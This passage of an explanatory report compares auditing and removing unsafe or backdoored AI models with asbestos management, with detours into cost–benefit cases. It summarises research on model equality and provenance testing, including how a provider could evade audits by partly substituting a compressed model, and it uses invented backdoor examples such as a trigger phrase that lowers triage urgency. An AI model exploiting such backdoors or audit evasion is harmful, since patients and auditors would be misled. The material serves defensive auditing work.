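3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages these counts among the reference answers (*R*), among the service's answers (*S*) and between the two sets (*B*). The test statistic is *R* + *S* − 2*B*, which should be close to zero if the sources are the same.
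4. The program repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both sets of answers drawn from the reference copy, to see how large the statistic gets by chance.
5. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if a result as large as the real one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In simulations, the test detected a typical altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing a model's 16-bit weights from the same weights at 32 bits. When Gao and colleagues compared entirely different models, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters.

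They then tested 31 services from nine companies, using a stricter 1% threshold and flagging a service only if it differed from both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions. The test flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flag shows only that the service differs from the reference copy. If the hospital compared LetterWell's model with Tern-8B, the test would probably flag a difference, because the supplier had fine-tuned Tern-8B to make it. The hospital could then wrongly clear a model derived from Tern-8B. The test is better suited to checking that a provider runs the exact model it advertises.

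Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. They simulated a provider that sent only some requests to a compressed copy of the model. When the compressed copy answered a fifth of the requests, the equality test did no better than chance. For smaller models, the test rarely detected compression even when the compressed copy answered every request.

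Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed copies, but these were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word would have led testers to accuse honest providers. Even with randomness switched off, outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

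Of the software tests tried, the strongest compares the probabilities a model assigns to each token, but many providers reveal few or none of those probabilities. The alternative is a secure chip that certifies which weights it has loaded. Using the chip on a busy server cut throughput by less than 3%, but the provider has to install it and agree to share the certificates.

### One test of descent in full

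*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) addresses the hospital's problem more directly. It presents a test of whether a model descends from a particular parent, using only the model's answers. The test relies on control models, which are similar to the suspected parent but are definitely not ancestors of the model under test.

1. The tester sends the same random, unpredictable prompts, up to 3,000 of them, to the suspect, the possible parent and every control. The tester records only the first token of each answer.
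2. A program calculates how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
3. There is one null hypothesis for each control, namely that the suspect agrees with the parent no more often than it agrees with that control.
4. A z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value for each null hypothesis.
5. The more controls there are, the more chances there are for a fluke. The tester therefore sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
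6. The test reports descent only if every p-value passes.

Suppose LetterWell's discharge-writer matches Tern-8B on 46% of 3,000 prompts and its closest control on 40%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the gap is nearly five standard errors, too large to be chance. If the figures were 41% and 40%, the p-value would be about 0.2, and the test would not identify the product as a descendant of Tern-8B. The product could still be one, because the test might have missed a weak resemblance.

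When the parent is unknown, the tester can include several candidates, pick the one that agrees with the suspect most often, and test it against the other candidates and the controls. Nikolić and colleagues did this with more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree reduced the number needed to about 500.

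Using more prompts revealed more relationships but also caused more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the parents the test named were correct in one set of models and less than 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. A hospital testing discharge-writer would therefore need other medical language models as controls, or it could mistake a shared medical style for shared ancestry.

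None of the models had more than 4 billion weights, and nobody was trying to hide their origins. The tester also needs to send random prompts straight to the model, so LetterWell's supplier would probably have to cooperate.

### What 2026 studies improved and what they broke

Newer tests are cheaper and better at detecting substitution. For *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Each model's answers were surprisingly consistent. One Qwen model answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer 53. The study, which cost under $35, used ten such requests in four languages and measured how much the patterns of answers differed between models.

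With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. A shorter version with 240 questions had an error rate of 9.5%.

*KBF* (2026) instead tests models on numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment, with no false alarms on the controls. It could also detect providers that mixed two models often enough to save much money. In a separate audit of 28 resold services, seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model.

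Identifying which model another was derived from remains harder. Bruckner's method assigned a model to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing. It correctly placed Cogito v2.1 beside the DeepSeek models it came from, but wrongly placed one of Nvidia's Llama derivatives closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, probably because heavy further training had overwritten the behavior inherited from Llama. The method also could not distinguish Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result rather than an accusation.

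Differences between providers also made models harder to identify. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that claimed to run the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than those of some pairs of different models. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, including some of the most capable.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) shows how easily a test can seem more accurate than it is. Providers often report how many tokens a prompt contains, and related models may split text in the same way. Chen sent 30 texts to pairs of models and checked whether the difference between their token counts stayed constant. This separated related from unrelated models perfectly in the 12 pairs used to set the threshold. Of 12 new pairs, six gave no usable result because of request limits or missing counts. Four of the other six pairs were related,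 and the test missed two of them.

Chen treats a failed measurement as "uninformative" and never as evidence that two models differ. Likewise, if a supplier blocks the test prompts, the product should stay on the register as presumed unsafe.

All the tests that compare a service with a reference copy also become harder to run if a provider shuts down an unsafe hosted model, because nobody outside the company can then collect new reference answers. To check whether a reseller was still running a copy, investigators would need answers saved before the shutdown. With an open-weight model like Tern-8B, anyone who already has the weights can produce new reference answers at any time.

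### Tests that use only network traffic

A hospital's network logs usually show which servers each product contacts, even when the messages are encrypted. If LetterWell connects to a known AI provider whenever a doctor drafts a letter, it almost certainly uses a hosted model. The server's address normally identifies the provider but not the model. The logs would not show a provider that LetterWell's supplier contacts through its own server, or a model that runs inside the product.

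Patterns in encrypted traffic may reveal more about which model a system runs. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) calculated 176 statistics from the size, timing and order of data packets, without using addresses or message contents. The statistics could identify which language model had answered. However, the researchers controlled the prompts, and the kind of prompt also affects the timing. The method would probably work less well in a hospital, where doctors' notes vary and a supplier's server could change the timing further.

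### Fingerprints planted by developers

A developer can prepare for a search by planting a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. The usual method is to train the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt. If Tern-8B's developer had done this, the hospital could send LetterWell the secret prompt and look for the response, without needing controls or a reference copy.

Planted fingerprints vary in how well they survive changes to the model. In *DNF* (2026), a fingerprint called HashChain disappeared completely after fine-tuning, while another, IF, still worked every time. But in *CTCC* (2025), removing 20% of the model's weights stopped IF from working. Results for merged models conflict. IF survived merging well in *DNF* but quickly disappeared in *KinGuard* (2026), which used a different set of merges.

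Newer fingerprints seem sturdier. The one proposed in *KinGuard* worked nearly every time after the model carrying it was merged with another, and most of those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived both compression and fine-tuning. However, the inventors ran these tests themselves. Developers also have to plant these fingerprints before release, so copies already in use would not have them.

A watermark in a model's text is less specific, because a provider may use the same watermark for several models. Either mark is strong evidence if a test finds it, but a test that finds no mark is only weak evidence that the model is absent.

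### Light and electron microscopes

Asbestos laboratories also have a cheap test and a more sensitive one. For building materials, analysts usually start with a polarised light microscope, identifying fibres by their shape and how they bend light. This is quick, but the microscope cannot resolve fibres thinner than about 0.2 micrometres, and visual estimates are unreliable for samples with less than about 1% asbestos. An electron microscope can show much finer fibres, which analysts identify by their chemistry and crystal structure. It can detect far smaller amounts of asbestos, but testing each sample costs several times as much.

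For floor tiles, which can contain very fine asbestos fibres, New York State accepts a positive result from a light microscope but requires an electron microscope to confirm a negative one. A search for unsafe models could treat hashes the same way. A matching hash would be enough to list a product for action, but a mismatch would lead to a comparison of the models' weights.

Unlike microscopes, prompt-based tests can raise false alarms as well as miss models, so their positive results also need confirming.

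### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an organisation tests 100,000 systems, and 1,000 of them (1%) contain an unsafe model. The test has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the affected systems, and a specificity of 98%, meaning it clears 98% of the others.

The test detects 950 of the 1,000 affected systems. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 unaffected systems, which is 1,980. Only 950 of the 2,930 alarms, about a third, are therefore true. There are 99 unaffected systems for every affected one, so even a 2% error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones.

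With the 7.3% error rates from Bruckner's study, the organisation would find 927 affected systems and wrongly flag about 7,200 others, so only 11% of the alarms would be true. The 90–95% that Nikolić and colleagues report would not hold here either, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two sets were derivatives, leaving relatively few unrelated models to cause false alarms.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The figures in the table are for two hypothetical tests of this kind, each with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

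| Rule | Affected systems found | Affected systems missed | Unaffected systems flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Both tests must flag the system | About 902 | About 98 | About 40 | 96% |
| Either test can flag the system | About 997 | About 3 | About 3,920 | 20% |

The organisation could require positive results from two tests before an expensive replacement. This would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would miss almost twice as many unsafe systems as using one test. If missing an unsafe system could be deadly, the organisation might restrict every system that either test flags while engineers investigate.

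Two tests that compare outputs are unlikely to be fully independent, because models trained on similar text can trigger false alarms in both. Suppose half of the first test's 1,980 false alarms have this cause and the second test repeats all of them. Requiring both tests to agree would then leave about 1,010 false alarms, instead of the 40 expected if the tests were independent, and fewer than half of all alarms would be true. Running the same test twice has the same problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap and model equality testing together on resold services because they give different kinds of evidence, but both still rely on the models' answers.

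A better second test would compare the models' weights, which can distinguish unrelated models that produce similar text. The organisation would need the supplier's files only for the 2,930 systems that the first test flagged. It could further reduce false alarms by starting with the systems most likely to be affected. In a group where 20% of systems were affected, 92% of those that the first test flagged would be affected, even without a second test.

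## The risks of removing, isolating and leaving in place

Once tests confirm that a product contains an unsafe model, the owner has to decide whether to remove it, isolate it or leave it in place. Deleting the model stops any harm it could do in that product, but it also ends the useful work the model did, and a replacement may have faults of its own. Asbestos experts have argued about a similar choice for decades, and the debate continues in Britain.

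### What owners can do with asbestos

In its 2002 guide, HSE tells building owners to leave asbestos in place if it is in good condition, and to keep checking it. Wall panels in a busy corridor may need checking every month, and a ceiling in a remote, unoccupied building only once a year or less.

Damaged asbestos needs more than checking. Workers can repair slight damage, for example by filling a hole in pipe insulation with ordinary plaster. They can also seal the material with a coating or a liquid that soaks in and hardens, or enclose it behind a barrier that is as airtight as possible. HSE recommends removal if none of these is practical.

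Even the milder measures can go wrong. A sealant adds weight, which can pull a loose coating off the ceiling. An enclosure hides the asbestos, so the next builder may not know it is there unless somebody records it. If the asbestos was there to protect a steel beam from fire, the enclosure must not weaken that protection.

### Seven options for an AI model

The owner of a product with an unsafe model has a similar range of choices. The first three in the table are forms of removal, the next two are isolation, and the last two are management in place.

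| Option | What the owner does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with a replacement | Deletes the model and installs a different one | The new model may have faults that nobody has found yet |
| Removal with a return to older methods | Deletes the model and gives its work to staff or simpler software | Staff may be too few or out of practice |
| Rollback | Reinstalls an earlier version of the product, from before it contained the model | Old security flaws may return |
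| Switching off one function | Stops using the model for the dangerous task but keeps it for others | The fault may affect the other tasks too |
| Cutting permissions and connections | Stops the model from sending messages, changing records or reaching other systems | People may still act on its harmful answers |
| Adding human checks | Has someone review each output before anyone acts on it | Reviewers may miss errors or approve outputs out of habit |
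| Continued use under watch | Keeps using the model, with a register entry and regular reviews | The fault may cause harm between reviews |

Owners can combine these options. A hospital could cut a product's connections on the day of the warning and take several months to choose a replacement.

Rolling back to the previous release is quick, but it often won't remove the model, because developers seldom change models between releases.

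Human checks help only with errors that a person can see. A doctor who compares a discharge letter with the patient's notes can catch a wrong dose. But if a scheduling model slightly favours some patients over others, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and a reviewer could approve all of them.

### The evidence for leaving sound asbestos alone

*Asbestos: scientific developments and implications for public policy* (Mossman, Bignon and colleagues, *Science*, January 1990) made a well-known argument against removing asbestos. It found that the available data did not support the idea that low-level exposure in buildings and schools was a health hazard. Air samples from more than 400 buildings showed no difference between indoor and outdoor asbestos levels, according to Reason's *Worse than the Disease* (1990).

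Mossman and colleagues also argued that removing undamaged asbestos can disturb the fibres and do more harm than leaving it in place, as Flax (1990) reported in *Educators React Cautiously to New Asbestos Study*. "People get frightened and they remove everything," said Bernard Gee, a co-author. An EPA official replied that the rules for schools required removal in very few cases. But Corn, another co-author, wrote in *Airborne Concentrations of Asbestos-in-air in Buildings and Exposure of Occupants* that removal had been the most common response.

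Critics questioned the authors' independence. A lawyer for the National School Boards Association pointed out that several of them had taken part in a symposium partly funded by the asbestos industry. Gee had worked for former asbestos manufacturers, but said this had not influenced the conclusions and that the industry had not funded the study. The argument relied partly on the claim that chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos in American schools, was less dangerous than other types, but William Nicholson of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine said there was no evidence of a substantial difference.

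Later work mostly supported Mossman and colleagues on the risk to people who simply use a building. *Exposure to airborne asbestos in buildings* (1992) analysed 2,892 air samples from 315 buildings and found an average of 0.00013 longer asbestos fibres per millilitre of air. The buildings were not a random sample, because all of them were the subject of asbestos lawsuits. Europe's workplace limit was still 0.1 in early 2021, about 770 times the average found. Schools had higher levels than the other buildings, though, and a workplace limit is not a safe level for children.

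An expert panel similarly concluded in the Health Effects Institute's *Asbestos in public and commercial buildings* (1991) that the added cancer risk for occupants of well-maintained buildings was probably lower than the risk from radon or secondhand smoke. Caretakers and maintenance workers could face an appreciably higher risk, and removal workers had the highest potential exposure. The EPA also considered the risk to occupants small and was more concerned about maintenance staff.

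The panel warned that removing asbestos improperly could raise fibre levels persistently. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told British MPs about experiments in the 1980s in which stripping all the asbestos out of a building raised the level of fibres in the air enormously. The level was still higher than before the work when people moved back in six months later.

### The evidence for planned removal

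Air samples taken in a quiet building are little guide to how much asbestos is released when somebody drills into the ceiling. *A Radiographic Survey of Public School Building Maintenance and Custodial Employees* (Anderson, Hanrahan and colleagues, 1992) examined chest X-rays of 457 school workers and found abnormalities consistent with asbestos-related disease in 29 of them. Exposure in earlier jobs did not explain these abnormalities. An abnormal X-ray does not necessarily mean that someone is ill, but the results suggest that asbestos in schools was being disturbed.

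In April 2022, the British Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee recommended removing all asbestos from non-domestic buildings within 40 years, starting with the most dangerous material and with high-risk places such as schools. France already had a 40-year plan. The committee's report, *The Health and Safety Executive's approach to asbestos management*, records arguments for and against removal. Trade unions said that leaving asbestos in place was meant to be only temporary, and that owners could use a loose definition of "good condition" to avoid paying for repairs. Campaigners added that buildings become more likely to release fibres as they age.

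The government rejected the deadline in July 2022, in a reply published by the Work and Pensions Committee. It argued that early removal would certainly expose more removal workers to asbestos, and that there was no compelling evidence that the benefit to building users would justify this. It also feared that a deadline would encourage careless removal. It said existing law would eventually eliminate asbestos anyway, because owners must remove it before refurbishment or demolition.

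Stephen Timms, who chaired the committee, answered that exposure would probably rise even without a deadline as owners refitted buildings to save energy, according to UKATA's *Committee Publishes Government Response to Asbestos Management Report*. By June 2025, Timms was the minister responsible for asbestos policy and had set no deadline either. In a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Asbestos Removal* (2025), he said the government had to plan for a possible surge in removals, because owners might remove asbestos without proper controls. He was considering a one-off census of asbestos in buildings to provide evidence for a removal strategy.

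Leaving asbestos in place works only if owners manage it well, and many do not. Timms told MPs that 8% of the more than 1,000 schools inspected since September 2022 had needed enforcement action. In 2024–25, inspectors gave written advice or an enforcement notice in 40% of cases involving commercial buildings with asbestos. Government research from 2019 found that fewer than 2% of school maintenance workers who might disturb asbestos had appropriate training, according to BOHS's *Asbestos still present in 83% of state schools in England, experts warn*.

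In April 2026, unions, charities and industry groups formed a National Asbestos Taskforce to campaign for compulsory, phased removal (ARCA, *Minister Timms Welcomes New National Asbestos Taskforce*, 2026). ARCA, one of its members, represents the contractors who would do the work. The changes to the asbestos rules that HSE announced in November did not include a deadline for removal. The asbestos consultants' organisation NORAC (2026) welcomed the changes but called for priority removal from schools and hospitals. Later that month, a minister told the House of Lords that HSE does not know how many schools and hospitals contain asbestos, because owners do not have to report it (UK Parliament, *Public Buildings*, 2026).

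Both sides would remove badly damaged asbestos that nobody can repair or seal. They disagree about sound material in buildings that will stand for decades. The right choice for that material depends on how often people will disturb it and how much fibre a well-run removal releases, and the evidence on both is thin. HSE's two air studies of British schools covered four schools in 1986 and seven in 2006. Professor John Cherrie told the committee that there was no evidence on whether removal should go faster or slower. Peto, who opposes a national removal programme without better data, suggested measuring the air in some schools before and after planned removals. That would be a good test, but it might miss short, heavy exposures, which Peto thinks could account for most of the asbestos people inhale.

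### Which arguments apply to AI models

Leaving asbestos in place makes sense only if it is in good condition and stays undisturbed, but a model runs whenever someone uses the product. Leaving an unsafe model in place is therefore comparable only if the trigger for its unsafe behavior is very unlikely to reach it, or if little would happen when it did.

A low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model is safe to leave in place, because it may not reflect rare events, such as an input that triggers a backdoor.

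A model's weights can stay identical for 20 years while the conditions around the model change. A hospital may start treating different kinds of patients, or an attacker may publish a new way of triggering the fault. A supplier may also give the model more permissions, so that a program that used to draft letters can now send them. Inspecting the file would not reveal any of these changes, so an owner who keeps an unsafe model needs to review it after they happen as well as on fixed dates.

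Removing an unsafe AI model can cause harm through the loss of the work it was doing or through whatever replaces it. The strongest argument against removing asbestos is that the removal itself spreads the hazard, but this mostly does not apply to AI models. Deleting a model does not release copies of it or endanger the engineer who deletes it.

Timms's worry about a surge does apply to AI models. If researchers found a popular model unsafe, thousands of owners might ask the same few suppliers for a replacement in the same week, and the suppliers might skip tests to keep up. Many owners would probably choose the same new model, and a fault in it could then affect all of them at once.

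An owner who leaves a low-risk model in place could also adapt the British rule about refurbishment and commit to removing the model at the next major upgrade, when engineers will be testing the whole system anyway.

### Hazards of removing a model

The owner may not know everything the model does. For example, someone who deleted Gemini Nano from Chrome because they never used its writing help could also lose its scam detection. The owner should find out what the model protects against before removing it, as they would with asbestos fireproofing on a steel beam.

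A rushed replacement can be worse than the original. Some of the hurried Ripple20 patches, for example, introduced new flaws. The owner can watch for a known fault in the original or block the inputs that trigger it, but cannot do either for an undiscovered fault in the replacement.

Replacing a model can also cause errors in software that uses its output. Suppose a bank's old model scored payments from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud, and the bank blocked everything above 80. A new model may be better at ranking payments by fraud risk but give most of them higher scores. If the bank keeps the limit at 80, it will block many honest customers' payments.

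Staff have to adjust as well. Nurses who have used a triage tool for two years may have learned that it underrates abdominal pain in older patients, and they correct for this without thinking. If its replacement handles abdominal pain well but underrates head injuries, their old corrections become mistakes, and they aren't in the habit of correcting for head injuries. More errors could reach patients for a while, even if the new model makes fewer.

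An owner can reduce these risks by running the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting anyone act on the new model's answers, and examining the cases where the two differ. This keeps the unsafe model in use for longer, so it makes sense only if isolation or human checks can control the fault until the old model is replaced.

### Fallback in industrial systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories have long had to plan for equipment failures. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.

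The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for important decisions, to design systems so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

An owner who removes a model can return to manual work only if somebody still knows how to do it. A control room that has used a model for ten years may have nobody who remembers the old procedure, and its written instructions may describe equipment that no longer exists. The operator would need to practise running the plant without the model while the model still works, for example for one shift every few months. These drills would also show how long the plant could run without it.

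The agencies also prefer that the industrial network send data out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access back in, which makes the plant easier to isolate. Staff can turn off the screen and carry on if the model only displays advice there, but if it adjusts valves directly, cutting its connection could leave them in the wrong position. The plant therefore needs a safe default setting for the valves before the model is disconnected.

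### A hospital triage tool

The choice among these options depends on the installation, as three invented examples illustrate. In the first, an emergency department uses a tool built on a derivative of Tern-8B. Patients type in their symptoms, the tool suggests how urgently each patient needs treatment, and a nurse confirms the suggestion. Researchers discover that a certain phrase makes the model assign the lowest urgency, whatever the symptoms. They do not know whether other phrases have the same effect.

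The department sees 300 patients a day. A nurse takes two minutes to confirm the tool's suggestion and five to assess a patient without it. Returning to manual triage would raise the daily work from 10 hours to 25, which would take about two extra nursing shifts. If the hospital can find the nurses, it should switch off the suggestions that day, because patients type directly into the model and one could enter a trigger by accident.

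If the hospital cannot find enough nurses, longer queues could harm more patients than the backdoor would, so a targeted check would be better. The known fault only lowers urgency ratings, so nurses could fully reassess just the patients the tool rates least urgent. If these are 100 of the 300, the extra work is five hours a day. The nurses should not see the tool's rating until they have made their own, or they may just agree with it.

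This plan would be harder to justify if there were evidence that the fault could also raise urgency, because falsely urgent cases would delay patients who really are in danger. A tested replacement would make removal much easier. Proof from the supplier that its fine-tuning had removed the backdoor would too, though the hospital might then not need to remove the model.

### A grid forecasting model

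In the second example, an electricity grid operator uses a model to predict the next day's demand, and a program uses the forecast to schedule power stations. The supplier finds that the model sometimes badly underestimates demand during unusual weather. The operator still has its previous statistical method, which has an average error of 3%, compared with 1.5% for the model. At a peak demand of 40,000 megawatts, those errors are 1,200 and 600 megawatts.

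Here the operator should first cut the automatic link, so that a person approves each schedule. It can then run both the model and the older method every day and investigate when they disagree by more than usual. In mild weather, it could keep using the model this way while the supplier trains a new one. If forecasters expect a severe cold spell, it should switch to the older method and keep more power stations ready, because that method's ordinary errors are larger but more predictable.

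This advice assumes that the older method still works. If nobody has updated it since large numbers of households bought electric cars, its error could be far above 3%, and the operator would have to test it on recent data before trusting it. If an attacker could cause the underestimates by altering the weather data, waiting for mild weather would be no protection. In that case, the operator should stop using the model's forecasts until it has secured the data.

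### An offline sensor

A water company has 2,000 sealed sensors on its pumps. Each contains a small model that monitors the pump's vibration and turns on a warning light if it detects signs of bearing wear. Researchers show that a specially designed vibration can keep the light off. The sensors have no network connection, and engineers inspect every pump twice a year anyway.

Of the three, this is the most like undamaged asbestos. An attacker would have to stand beside the pump with equipment to shake it, and could do more damage by breaking the pump. Replacing the sensors would mean stopping 2,000 pumps and opening their housings, which could let in water or disturb a working bearing. The company should add the sensors to its register, tell its engineers not to rely on the light alone, and buy a different model when the sensors wear out.

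The decision would change if the light also failed to come on during ordinary bearing wear, because it could then fail without an attacker. It would also change if the company stopped the twice-yearly inspections to save money, or connected the sensors to a system that shuts pumps down automatically. The people who make those two changes may not know about the fault, so the register entry should say that both changes require a new review.

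## What removal costs and when it is worth it

The water company could leave its sensors alone because replacing them would clearly cost more than the fault was likely to cost. Most cases are less obvious, and the owner has to estimate what removal would cost, how much harm it would prevent, and whether isolation would work nearly as well for less money. Governments have published accounts of several large removal programmes, and early estimates for these programmes were often badly wrong.

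### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | One-off part | Part that grows with the number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Developing an identification test | Checking each suspect system |
| Replacement | Choosing or training another model and adapting the product to it | Adjusting settings at each site, or fitting new hardware |
| Testing and recertification | Testing the new version and getting a regulator's approval | Checking that it works at each site |
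| Lost service | Almost nothing | Downtime and slower work at each site |
| Disposal | Writing a procedure for erasing the weights | Clearing each device and its backups, or destroying hardware that nobody can erase |

Popular products are cheaper to fix per customer because more customers share the large one-off costs. Suppose LetterWell's supplier spends $2 million on training and testing a replacement for discharge-writer. That is $5,000 per hospital if 400 hospitals use LetterWell, but $500,000 if only four do. So unsafe models could last longest in old or unusual products with few users. Asbestos removal has fewer economies of scale because workers have to strip each roof separately.

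The cost of searching depends on how many suspect systems have to be inspected, whether or not they contain the model. If an inspection costs $2,000 and 1% of the suspect systems contain the model, finding each copy costs an average of $200,000. Raising the hit rate to 20%, by choosing where to look as Flint did, would cut that to $10,000. Once an owner has found the model, the search money is spent and should not affect the choice between removal and isolation.

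### An estimate for British schools and hospitals

In 2023 the charity Mesothelioma UK published a cost–benefit analysis of removing all asbestos from British schools and hospitals within ten years. The British Safety Council's *Asbestos in schools* reports that the analysis estimated savings to the economy of almost £12 billion over 50 years, including about £3.6 billion for the public finances. The Council's *Mesothelioma caused by asbestos in UK schools and hospitals* reports that the benefits would be three times the cost. This implies that removal would cost about £4 billion, or £6 billion if the £12 billion is net of that cost.

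Nobody has carried out the programme, so the estimate can't be compared with actual results. Removal contractors, asbestos testing firms and unions that campaign for removal supported the analysis (Saje Impact, *Andy Reed joins Clear the Air Mesothelioma UK report launch*, 2023).

The benefits are harder to estimate than the cost. Mesothelioma UK calculated that disease caused by asbestos in schools and hospitals cost the economy just over £1.3 billion in 2023, according to Irwin Mitchell's *The value of clearing asbestos from our public buildings*. But most people who fell ill in 2023 had inhaled the fibres decades earlier, and removal cannot undo past exposure. The saving depends on how much asbestos people in these buildings inhale now, which few studies have measured. However, HSE's figures probably understate deaths among school and hospital staff. They leave out people who died after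 74 and classify people by their last job, so a teacher who later worked in a shop is counted as a shop worker.

Schools often remove asbestos during planned rebuilding or major repairs, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools*. This should cost less than removing it separately, because the builders have already closed the rooms.

### The US asbestos ban of 1989

In 1989 the EPA banned the manufacture, import and sale of most asbestos products. The ban did not require anyone to remove asbestos from existing buildings, but judges in a lawsuit against it examined the EPA's calculations in unusual detail. The EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting (valuing future benefits less than present ones), at a cost of $450–800 million.

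That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) reports that studies at the time supported valuing a life at $1.6 million to $8.5 million, so the ban as a whole looked reasonable. But nearly three-quarters of the lives saved would come from restricting brakes and similar products. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit appeals decision that overturned the ban, lists much higher costs per life for some other products.

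| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The court found several faults in the EPA's reasoning. The agency had compared a ban only with taking no further action, and had not calculated what milder measures would cost or achieve, even though the law required it to choose the least burdensome measure that would work.

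The EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of the substitutes, though it acknowledged that making iron pipe might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe. New cars came with brakes designed for other materials, but there was credible evidence that older cars, whose brakes were designed for asbestos, would stop less well with asbestos-free replacements.

The EPA counted only the lives that the ban would save over 13 years, then justified the high costs by citing lives that the ban would save after that. It also discounted the benefits from the date when people would have inhaled the fibres, although the disease usually develops decades later.

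Correcting these faults could have raised or lowered the estimated cost per life saved. Counting the risks of substitutes and discounting from the date of disease would have raised it, but counting lives saved after 13 years would have lowered it. The decision therefore showed that the EPA's figures were unreliable, not that every part of the ban cost too much. Even so, according to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not use that power again in the following decades to ban a chemical already on the market.

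The owner of an unsafe model could make the same mistakes by comparing removal only with doing nothing, or by assuming the replacement is safe. The older cars are in a similar position to the bank whose fraud limit suited only its old model.

### Poland's 2032 target

Poland plans to remove all its asbestos products by the end of 2032. The economy ministry's *Program Oczyszczania Kraju z Azbestu na lata 2009–2032* (2010) assumed that 14.5 million tonnes were in use and estimated the total cost at 40.4 billion zloty. The ministry expected a reliable inventory by 2012.

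By April 2026 the country had removed 2.2 million tonnes and had 7.0 million recorded tonnes left, according to the development ministry, which now runs the register (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, 2026). At the current rate of about 200,000 tonnes a year, removing the rest would take 35 years. Meeting the deadline would require removing more than a million tonnes a year.

The recorded amount of asbestos products left in Poland has hardly changed since April 2022, when the state audit office (NIK) reported 7.04 million tonnes in *Usuwanie wyrobów zawierających azbest*. Over the next four years, the total removed rose by about 800,000 tonnes, but local authorities added about 760,000 tonnes to the inventory. If the inventory is incomplete, a removal programme can appear much closer to finishing than it is.

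NIK blamed the slow pace mainly on subsidies that paid for removing and disposing of asbestos but not for a new roof. Figures in *Program Oczyszczania Kraju z Azbestu na lata 2009-2032 i rola Bazy Azbestowej* (Drelich-Sikorska, 2025) show that most of the recorded products still in place are on barns, sheds and other outbuildings. When the government offered farmers money for new roofs, 92,500 applied. It has signed more than 50,000 contracts worth 630 million zloty, under which it expects 358,000 tonnes to be removed. This demand supports NIK's explanation, and a fund that paid owners to delete unsafe models but not to replace them would probably have the same problem.

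Searching cost much less than removal. The government spent 31 million zloty on grants for inventories, or about 3 zloty per recorded tonne, while the national environment fund alone spent more than 500 zloty for each tonne it helped to remove. But the auditors found that the national register did not match local records in 18 of the 23 municipalities they checked, so spending more on the search might have been worthwhile.

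The 40.4 billion zloty estimate is hard to check, because owners paid part of the cost themselves and the ministry's accounts cover only public money. The government has become less committed to complete removal. It had already argued in its 2010 plan that digging up asbestos pipes and road surfaces did more harm than good. A draft law would let owners leave certain products in place, and it sets no deadline.

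### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In 2020 the US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help telecoms companies replace network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which the government considers a security risk. The companies' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

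The money covered only about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the smaller companies got full funding in spring 2025. They had until 8 May 2026 to finish, but a week before the deadline the FCC gave 26 companies more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

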